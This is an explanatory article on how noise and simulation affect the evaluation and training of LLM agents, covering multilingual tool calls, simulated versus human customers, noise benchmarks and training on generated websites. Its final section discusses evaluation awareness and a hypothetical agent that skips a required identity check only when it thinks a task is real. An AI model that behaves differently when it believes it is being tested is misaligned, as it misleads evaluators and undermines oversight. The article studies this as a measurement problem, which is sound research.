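The observation row is the closest match to observational noise, but the rows overlap. Suppose an agent calls a tool to cancel an order and receives a timeout error. If the order was cancelled but the confirmation was lost, the transition was normal and the observation failed. If the order is still active, the transition failed. The agent sees the same error in both cases, so it should look up the order before trying again. A simulator in which a timeout always means that nothing happened would make immediate retries look safe, and an agent that learned to retry payments this way could charge a customer twice.

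### Chinese requests and English tools

Liu and colleagues' main example is a language mismatch. When requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The measurements come from an earlier study by Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), *Lost in Execution*, which shares two authors with the position paper. The main text of the original presents the results as charts, and Liu and colleagues give the rates:

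| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Luo and colleagues started from an English test in which a model reads one request, chooses among several functions and fills in the parameters. They had GPT-5 translate the requests, and team members who spoke each language checked the meaning. The function names and descriptions stayed in English. A call counted as correct only if the function, the parameter names and the values all matched the expected ones.

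The most common new error was choosing the right function but filling in its parameters in the user's language, such as using the Chinese name for New York. The team confirmed the cause with a second set of translations that left the expected values in English. Errors then fell for several models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-70B, in some cases to the English rate or below, so those models had evidently understood the Chinese requests. With Igbo requests, however, models rarely copied Igbo words into the parameters and more often misunderstood the request.

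The team tried telling the model to use English values, translating the request first, and translating the values afterwards. These simple remedies helped with Chinese and Hindi but did not raise performance to the English level. Translation can itself produce a value that has the right meaning but does not match the expected text.

The rates therefore depend partly on the checker. A real service that accepts Chinese place names would have carried out some of the calls counted as failures. Rewording the English requests without changing their meaning also caused many more errors, because the models' values no longer matched the expected ones. In other cases, translation removed information that no model could reliably recover. The team accepted translations of "queen-size bed" that meant only "a large bed", but still marked a model wrong if it did not produce the original phrase.

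The experiment measures sensitivity to one nuisance factor. It does not measure a sim-to-real gap in the strict sense, since both scores come from a benchmark and no customer wrote any of the requests. How much performance an agent would lose in real use depends on how many of its users write in Chinese and what input its tools accept.

*SEATauBench* (2026) instead put the mismatch in the tool descriptions, translating some and leaving the rest in English. The average share of tasks completed in one attempt fell from 0.68 with English descriptions to 0.55 with five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language.

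Spoken requests can contain observational noise in a more literal sense. *BFCL Audio* adds background noise, accents and stumbles to about 6,200 spoken tasks. Every system did worse, and even the best dropped by about 10%. A mishearing can be hard to notice, because an agent that hears "Boston" instead of "Austin" can still make a valid booking.

### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

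Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. The larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026), recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and then ran 31 user simulators on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so differences in its success rate come from the users.

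The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and fewer with four models built specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions, so a simulator that makes the agent's job harder is not necessarily more realistic.

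The conversations also differed. With GPT-4o as the simulator, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. This made the task easier because the agent had to ask for less missing information.

To compare simulators, the team scored how closely the rate M of each behaviour matched the human rate H:

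100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

A perfect match scores 100. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The team averaged such scores within four groups: communication style (D₁), sharing of information (D₂), clarification (D₃) and reaction to errors (D₄). The overall index adds two more measures:

Index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval]/6

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users, after grouping tasks by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were compared with one another in the same way. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

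The checker's rewards also differed from people's judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, participants judged failed tasks successful slightly more often than passed ones. As with galaxy mergers, neither set of labels is a perfect standard. A customer in a chat can't see whether the agent has changed the wrong record, and other researchers have found faults in τ-bench's tasks and rewards. Here, though, researchers can settle some of the disagreements by inspecting the database.

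### When average success hides the errors

The smaller study, published by Seshadri and colleagues in January 2026, looked at who the users were. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18, the researchers ran every τ-bench retail task five times with simulated users, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points.

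The agent's success rate with simulated users was therefore 50% by design, and with American participants it was 45.2%. The gap was only 4.8 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, but the expected calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs.

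The way the tasks were selected may partly explain the first difference. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time with simulated users would still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. Chance in the selection is less likely to explain the second difference. GPT-4o completed about 68% of all retail tasks with simulated users, so fresh runs of tasks picked for a 60% score would more likely have raised the average than lowered it to 39%.

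Simulated users represented some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration errors for the two groups were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group were AAVE speakers. Because the study selected participants by race and dialect together, it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not significant.

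The agent's success rate also varied with the model that simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A benchmark that uses only one simulator would not measure this variation.

The people in both studies were also role-playing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the user alone in 62% and 40% of them, respectively. Some participants misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. A real customer can be unclear, but is unlikely to forget which item she wanted to return. Role-playing may have added errors that are rare in real use and left out others, such as those made by impatient customers whose own money is at stake.

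### Making simulated users less cooperative

Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling the simulator to behave more like a person, and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (May 2026) replaces the hand-written prompt with an automatic search. A program writes several personas for each task, which might be terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague. Each persona adds instructions on how to communicate, while the customer's goal, the database and the checker stay the same. A language model then repeatedly revises the program to raise two scores.

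The first score comes from a classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones, using 19 features such as message length and how often the user pushes back. The second measures whether the personas cover the full range of human behaviour, so that the program can't succeed by producing only one convincing type of customer. The human examples for the customer-service tasks are the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. The method resembles training against a domain classifier, except that it changes the simulator rather than the agent.

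A high score on those 19 features is weak evidence of realism, because the search optimized for that score. In a more convincing blind test, human judges took the new simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. Agents trained with the personas also did better with real people. Still, a conversation can look human without affecting the agent the way a conversation with a person would. Showing that the effects match would require comparing the agent's success rates with these personas and with people, task by task.

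### AgentNoiseBench

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add disturbances to existing tests instead of imitating whole users. They searched logs of conversations between users and agents for common and damaging problems, then sorted them into two types. User noise includes ambiguous or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic and questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete results, false or misleading information and excessive output.

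The types of noise come from real logs, but the strength does not. A language model rewrites user messages and tool results according to a prompt, and the team adjusted this prompt to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent:

maximize the loss in performance, provided that the task remains solvable

They then kept the prompt unchanged for all 24 models in the February 2026 paper. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also makes the noise a stress test. The scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, and they can't be used to estimate how often an agent will fail in practice.

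Performance fell by 20.8% on average, which the reported scores imply is a relative fall, not one of 20.8 percentage points. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and VitaBench both simulate conversations with users. The search tasks have no user, so user noise does not apply to them. The success rates below are averages over all the models and settings.

| Benchmark | No added noise | Tool noise | User noise |
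|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| VitaBench | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Search | 0.36 | 0.29 | Not applicable |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. The difference is large on τ²-bench but almost disappears on VitaBench. They reason that a model can often guess what a confused user meant but cannot learn what the database contains without the tool. Failed calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise. Ambiguous instructions had little effect.

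In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool output and the running environment one at a time, in 15,456 test cases with seven models. Disturbed tool output was the main source of failure.

The effect of reasoning on robustness is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that models that reason at length before answering are generally no more robust than others, and suggest that these models build elaborate explanations around the noise. However, tool noise reduced the reasoning models' average score on τ²-bench by 31%, compared with 38% for the other models. On VitaBench, the losses were 20% and 26%. The reasoning models lost more only on the search tasks, at 22% against 18%. The two groups contain different models, so these averages don't show that reasoning protects agents, but they give little support to the idea that it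 makes them more fragile.

### When noise changes the right action

For an agent, a nuisance factor is one that leaves the correct action unchanged. Liu and colleagues advise adding only this kind of noise to the agent's observations. For example, a request to return a lamp calls for the same action whether it is misspelt, rude or in Hindi. If the agent fails on one of these requests, the cause is the agent or its tools, because the task is the same.

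A timeout is a mixed case because it changes the correct next step, from replying to the customer to checking or retrying, but leaves the correct final database the same. A checker that uses only the final database can therefore still score the task fairly.

False tool results, by contrast, can make the reward penalize the better decision when no other tool or question could reveal the error. Suppose a customer wants to change an order that hasn't been sent, the shop's policy forbids changes after delivery, and the tool wrongly reports that the order has been delivered. An agent that trusts the tool and follows the policy will refuse and get a reward of 0, because the checker still requires the change. An agent that ignores the tool or the policy will get a reward of 1.

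If a second source is available, the right action is to check it, and how often this is worthwhile depends on the noise level. Suppose 20% of the orders that customers ask to change have already been delivered, and the tool always reports those correctly but also reports 5% of the others as delivered. The probability that a "delivered" result is true is

0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 83%

In a simulator whose tools never make mistakes, the probability is 100%, so checking is a wasted step. It falls to 96% at an error rate of 1%, and to 50% at an error rate of 25%, where an agent should check almost every time. Exaggerated tool errors therefore change which behaviour is correct, whereas exaggerated typing errors mostly make the same behaviour harder.

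Contradictory instructions raise a similar problem. If a customer asks for a refund to a card and later asks for it on a gift card, she may have changed her mind or misspoken. The agent should ask which she wants, but the checker compares the result with only one correct final database.

AgentNoiseBench includes false results and contradictory instructions. Its solvability rule guarantees that a correct solution still exists, but not that the correct action stays the same. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from agents that responded sensibly to bad information. Separating these cases would require defining a new correct outcome for every altered task, such as asking the customer to clarify or refusing when the available evidence supports a refusal.

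## Does training agents with simulated noise prepare them for real use?

Training with simulated noise makes agents better at handling simulated noise, but there is much less evidence about whether it helps in real use. The main noise-training experiment involved no real users or live tools, and the most detailed tests on live websites used agents trained without deliberately added noise.

That experiment comes from *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Its method, NoisyAgent, divides noise into user noise and tool noise, as AgentNoiseBench does.

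### How NoisyAgent trains an agent

A separate language model adds the noise. Before a task starts, it can rewrite the simulated customer's instructions so that the customer is vague, contradicts herself or adds irrelevant details. While the agent works, the noise-adding model can alter randomly selected tool results by replacing them with errors, cutting them short, or adding false or useless information. The customer's goal stays the same.

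The agent makes many attempts at each task, some clean and some noisy, and a grading model assigns each one a reward. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. The weight of an attempt is

A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. NoisyAgent puts clean and noisy attempts in separate groups.

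Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy attempts does. In a single group, μ and σ are both 0.5, so each success has a weight of +1 and each failure −1. The noisy attempts then have an average weight of −0.5 just because they were harder. With separate groups, a success has a weight of +1.73 under noise and +0.58 without it, so the agent learns more from a rare success under noise than from a routine success without it. A failure has a weight of −0.58 under noise and −1.73 without it.

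Training begins without noise. The program keeps track of

Δ = success rate on clean attempts − success rate on noisy attempts

When Δ falls below 0.05, the program makes the noise more severe and adds it to a larger share of attempts, up to half of them. Δ has the same form as the sim-to-real gap, but both of its terms come from simulation. Mixing clean and noisy attempts resembles Jakobi's advice to vary a robot simulator's noise between trials, since the agent can't rely on the noise being present.

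### Results with and without noise

Chen and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. For comparison, they trained the same models with the same algorithm on clean attempts only. The table gives the larger model's success rates, in percent, over four attempts per task. The first three rows come from τ²-bench and the others from VitaBench. The noisy versions come from AgentNoiseBench.

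| Tasks | Noisy test, clean training | Noisy test, noise training | Clean test, clean training | Clean test, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 37.72 | 43.20 | 58.55 | 60.31 |
| Airline | 39.00 | 46.00 | 46.50 | 49.50 |
| Telecom | 39.25 | 43.42 | 43.86 | 45.39 |
| Delivery | 23.75 | 28.75 | 27.25 | 29.00 |
| In-store services | 17.50 | 22.00 | 30.50 | 32.25 |
| Travel | 7.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 | 9.75 |

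Training with simulated noise raised the average score by 4.7 percentage points on noisy tests and 1.8 points on clean ones. The smaller model gained 3.8 and 1.3 points, respectively.

Chance could explain the difference in any single row. For example, the noisy retail scores correspond to 172 and 197 successes in 456 attempts. But noise training did better in every row, for both models and on both kinds of test, so chance variation in testing is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because the scores appear to come from one training run per model and method.

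Clean training made the larger model better at everything but also more sensitive to noise. Averaged over the six rows, noise lowered the untrained model's score by 7.2 points, the clean-trained model's by 8.5 and the noise-trained model's by 5.6. In retail, the noise-trained model still lost 17 points.

How noise is added during training matters a great deal. The next table shows the smaller model's results on the delivery tasks after the team removed parts of the method.

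| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed noise severity | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Adding noise to every attempt wasted most of the training, and the resulting model did worse than the clean-trained one even on noisy tests. Raising the severity of the noise gradually gained only 1.5 points on noisy tests, which is well within chance. The team did not test the groups separately, so each group's contribution is unknown.

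After noise training, the smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per noisy retail task, compared with 13.7 after clean training, and wrote about twice as much. Chen and colleagues interpret this as clearer and more efficient communication. However, its replies were also twice as long in clean tasks, where there was less to clear up. Real customers, unlike simulated ones, may not read such long replies.

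One example suggests how noise makes agents fail. A customer asked to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the agent's tools sometimes gave errors. The untrained model identified the right items and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never made the return. The noise-trained model completed the return. Chen and colleagues found that the untrained model failed this way, gathering the information but not acting on it, in 78% of the 23 tasks that only the noise-trained model completed. But this comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary training might have fixed many of these failures too.

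### A simulated test of simulated noise

These results resemble a classifier's score on simulated test images. The test noise came from a different prompt than the training noise, and was probably harder, given the 17-point loss in retail. But a language model generated both, and they contain nearly the same types of disturbance. Eight of the NoisyAgent paper's twelve authors also worked on AgentNoiseBench, so a type of noise they overlooked would probably be missing from both.

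The training and test tasks may also overlap. According to the paper's main text, the agents trained in newly generated environments, but according to an appendix, the training tasks came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks also used for testing. The comparison between clean and noisy training is still fair because both used the same tasks. If the appendix is right, though, the scores are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

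A model can score well on familiar noise and still fail on real data, as happened with the single-photon camera. An agent that handles simulated timeouts could similarly fail when a real booking system returns an error message it has never seen.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise can be more complex and change over time. They leave tests in a wider range of real settings to future work.

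### What happens on live websites?

Agents trained in simulation without deliberate noise improve on live websites. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent rebuild real websites, with databases, from screenshots. They collected attempts at tasks on 97 of these copies and trained two small models on the attempts that passed an automatic check. They then tested the models on 220 tasks on live sites that had not been copied.

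Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 13.18% to 20.45%, or from 29 tasks to 45. LLaMA-3.2-3B improved from 25 tasks to 54. It did almost as well, with 53 tasks, when trained on existing collections of web tasks. Chae and colleagues attribute that result to overlap between those collections and the test. Training Qwen3-4B on the same collections lowered its score from 29 tasks to 25.

Agents can get better at using real websites by training on invented ones. In *InfiniteWeb*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model create websites from short descriptions, with screenshots of real sites as a guide to style. On these sites they trained an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. After 600 training tasks, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 28.7% on live websites and from 24.5% to 31.4% on desktop applications.

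The improvement on desktop software suggests that the agent learned general habits. One task was to switch a program's language to Arabic. The untrained agent scrolled through part of the list, concluded that Arabic wasn't there and stopped after five steps, whereas the trained agent kept trying other ways to find it and succeeded.

Neither study measured the sim-to-real gap, which would require comparable tasks on simulated and live sites. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap is much smaller for websites than for robots if a simulated copy faithfully reproduces the site's functions. This is plausible because a website is already software, but they report no direct comparison between a copy and its original in their main text.

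The live tests also left out some of the noise. Chae and colleagues dropped 80 of the benchmark's 300 tasks because the sites blocked agents. *AutoWebWorld* (2026), which also trained on generated websites, kept only the nine most stable sites in its main live test because others denied access or required proof that the visitor was human. Excluding these sites is reasonable because a blocked page reveals little about an agent's skill, but blocked pages are among the tool failures that an agent would meet in practice.

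"Real-world" can be a loose term in this field. *WebWorld* (2026) applies it to gains on MiniWoB++ and WebArena, which are both sandboxes. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports results for agents trained first on synthetic experience and then in external environments. In those environments, they performed more than 40% better than agents trained from scratch, with less than a tenth of the external data. This approach resembles fine-tuning a classifier on a few real labels, but the test environments include WebArena, so not all of the results are evidence about live services.

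### Live tools and real people

Search engines allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can train one agent with a live engine and another with a simulated one. *ZeroSearch* (2025) used a language model as the simulated engine. Agents did worse than those trained with Google when this model had only been prompted to imitate real results, but as well or better when it had been fine-tuned to do so. The paper attributes the prompted model's worse performance to a remaining difference between its results and real ones. This is the closest parallel here to matched noise, although it concerns whole search results rather than errors alone.

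The format of search results matters too. *SSRL* (2025) trained models to answer their own searches from memory, then gave them results from Google or a local collection of texts. The models could use these results as long as the format matched the one from training.

Simulation can also teach habits that suit only the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained an agent with a simulated search engine that deliberately left details out of its result summaries. The agent learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. An agent trained with a live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. The simulation-trained agent scored 50.3% on a search benchmark and the other scored 45.6%, so the exaggerated difficulty seems to have helped in this case, though it also led the agent to open more than twice as many pages.

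A real environment can be too noisy to learn from easily. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model generates the tool results from a description of the tools and examples of their output. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), agents trained this way did better on an office-work benchmark than agents trained in the real environment. The survey suggests that the simulated results were more consistent. This fits NoisyAgent's finding that agents learn poorly when every attempt is noisy.

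Results from simulated tools can also apply to real ones. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced a simulated distance calculator with a live driving-distance service, then retrained and retested its models on records of real calls. Error messages, empty results and other disturbances affected the models in much the same way as before. However, the disturbances were still added deliberately, and the study replaced only one tool.

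The most relevant result for real users comes from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, in which agents trained with more difficult simulated customers also did better with people. This supports training with realistic user noise, but the paper doesn't test tool noise, which did more damage than user noise in AgentNoiseBench.

### How far does the comparison with instruments go?

Developers can measure the noise an agent encounters, as engineers measure the noise in a detector. The usage logs that Wang and colleagues searched could also supply a realistic frequency for each type of noise. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 workplace tools with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Simulators built from the documentation alone returned generic errors instead of the server's codes. Building them from the tools' observed behaviour roughly tripled the similarity of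 their text to the recordings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that user simulators fine-tuned on real conversations often imitate people better than prompted ones, but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user.

The distinction between the level and structure of noise also applies to agents. Suppose 5% of tool calls fail. If failures are independent, an immediate retry works 95% of the time. If they come from outages that last several minutes, an immediate retry almost always fails, and the agent should wait or tell the customer. An agent trained on the first pattern would learn the wrong response to the second, even though the failure rate is the same. NoisyAgent alters a random selection of results, so its failures probably resemble the first pattern more closely, but none of its tests compares the two patterns.

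The comparison is weaker when the noise is informative. Photon noise doesn't indicate whether a galaxy is merging, but an error message may mean that the task is impossible. NoisyAgent keeps every task solvable to avoid misleading rewards. As a side effect, the agent probably learns to treat every obstacle as temporary, though the experiments don't examine this. In real use, some orders can't be changed and some accounts don't exist. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* includes a test of whether agents refuse when an error is fatal, and noise-trained agents should have to pass a similar test.

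The noise an agent encounters also depends on what the agent does. A customer who has to answer the same question twice may become impatient or leave, whereas a detector's noise doesn't change when a classifier makes a mistake. Simulators reproduce such reactions poorly when the agent does something unexpected. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes how a simulator's responses drift from those of any real environment as the agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training data.

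Small error rates add up over a long task. If each tool result has a 5% chance of being wrong, an agent that makes 11 calls will receive at least one wrong result in 43% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues found that noise did the most damage in the middle of a task for most of the models they tested. They suggest this is because agents are still cautious at the beginning and have few choices left at the end.

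Language models also differ from galaxy classifiers in that their pretraining text is full of typing errors and unclear requests. Wang and colleagues argue that this helps the models work out what a confused user meant. If so, simulated outages should teach an agent more than simulated typing errors. NoisyAgent can't confirm this because its results don't separate user noise from tool noise. Pretraining alone is clearly not enough, though, since noise lowered Qwen3-32B's retail score from 49% to 31% without NoisyAgent training.

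Finally, the labels are less reliable than a galaxy simulation's, because the automatic checker can be wrong. Graduate students who examined a small sample of the tasks on the copied websites judged the checker correct in 76% of cases. If an agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, and the checker was wrong 24% of the time for successes and failures alike, then 56% of the attempts that passed would be failures, and the agent would train on them. The real figure may be much lower, because Chae and colleagues traced the most common errors to a fault in resetting the databases, which they could detect and correct by rerunning the checks.

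### What if the agent recognizes the simulation?

A language model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A galaxy classifier may also process simulated and real images differently, but an agent can reason about the difference and choose its actions accordingly.

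The effect on a test score depends on how often the agent recognizes the test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose an agent skips a required identity check in 10% of tasks it believes are real, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2% of tests, it will skip the check in 9.8% of all tests, close to the real rate. If it recognizes 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, and if it recognizes 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the real rate is still 10%.

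Varied, realistic errors might make a simulation harder for agents to recognize, but generic error messages like those in the documentation-based simulators could make it easier. So could customers who are always polite and give all their details at once. Chen and colleagues do not report whether their agents recognized the simulation, so some of what the agents learned about handling errors might apply only in environments that look like the training one.

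Without labelling any real conversations, developers could compare how often an agent retries failed calls, asks for clarification or skips a required check on similar requests in simulation and in real use. A large difference would show that the agent's behaviour in simulation is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. It would not prove that the agent had recognized the simulation, because the simulated errors or customers might be unrealistic.
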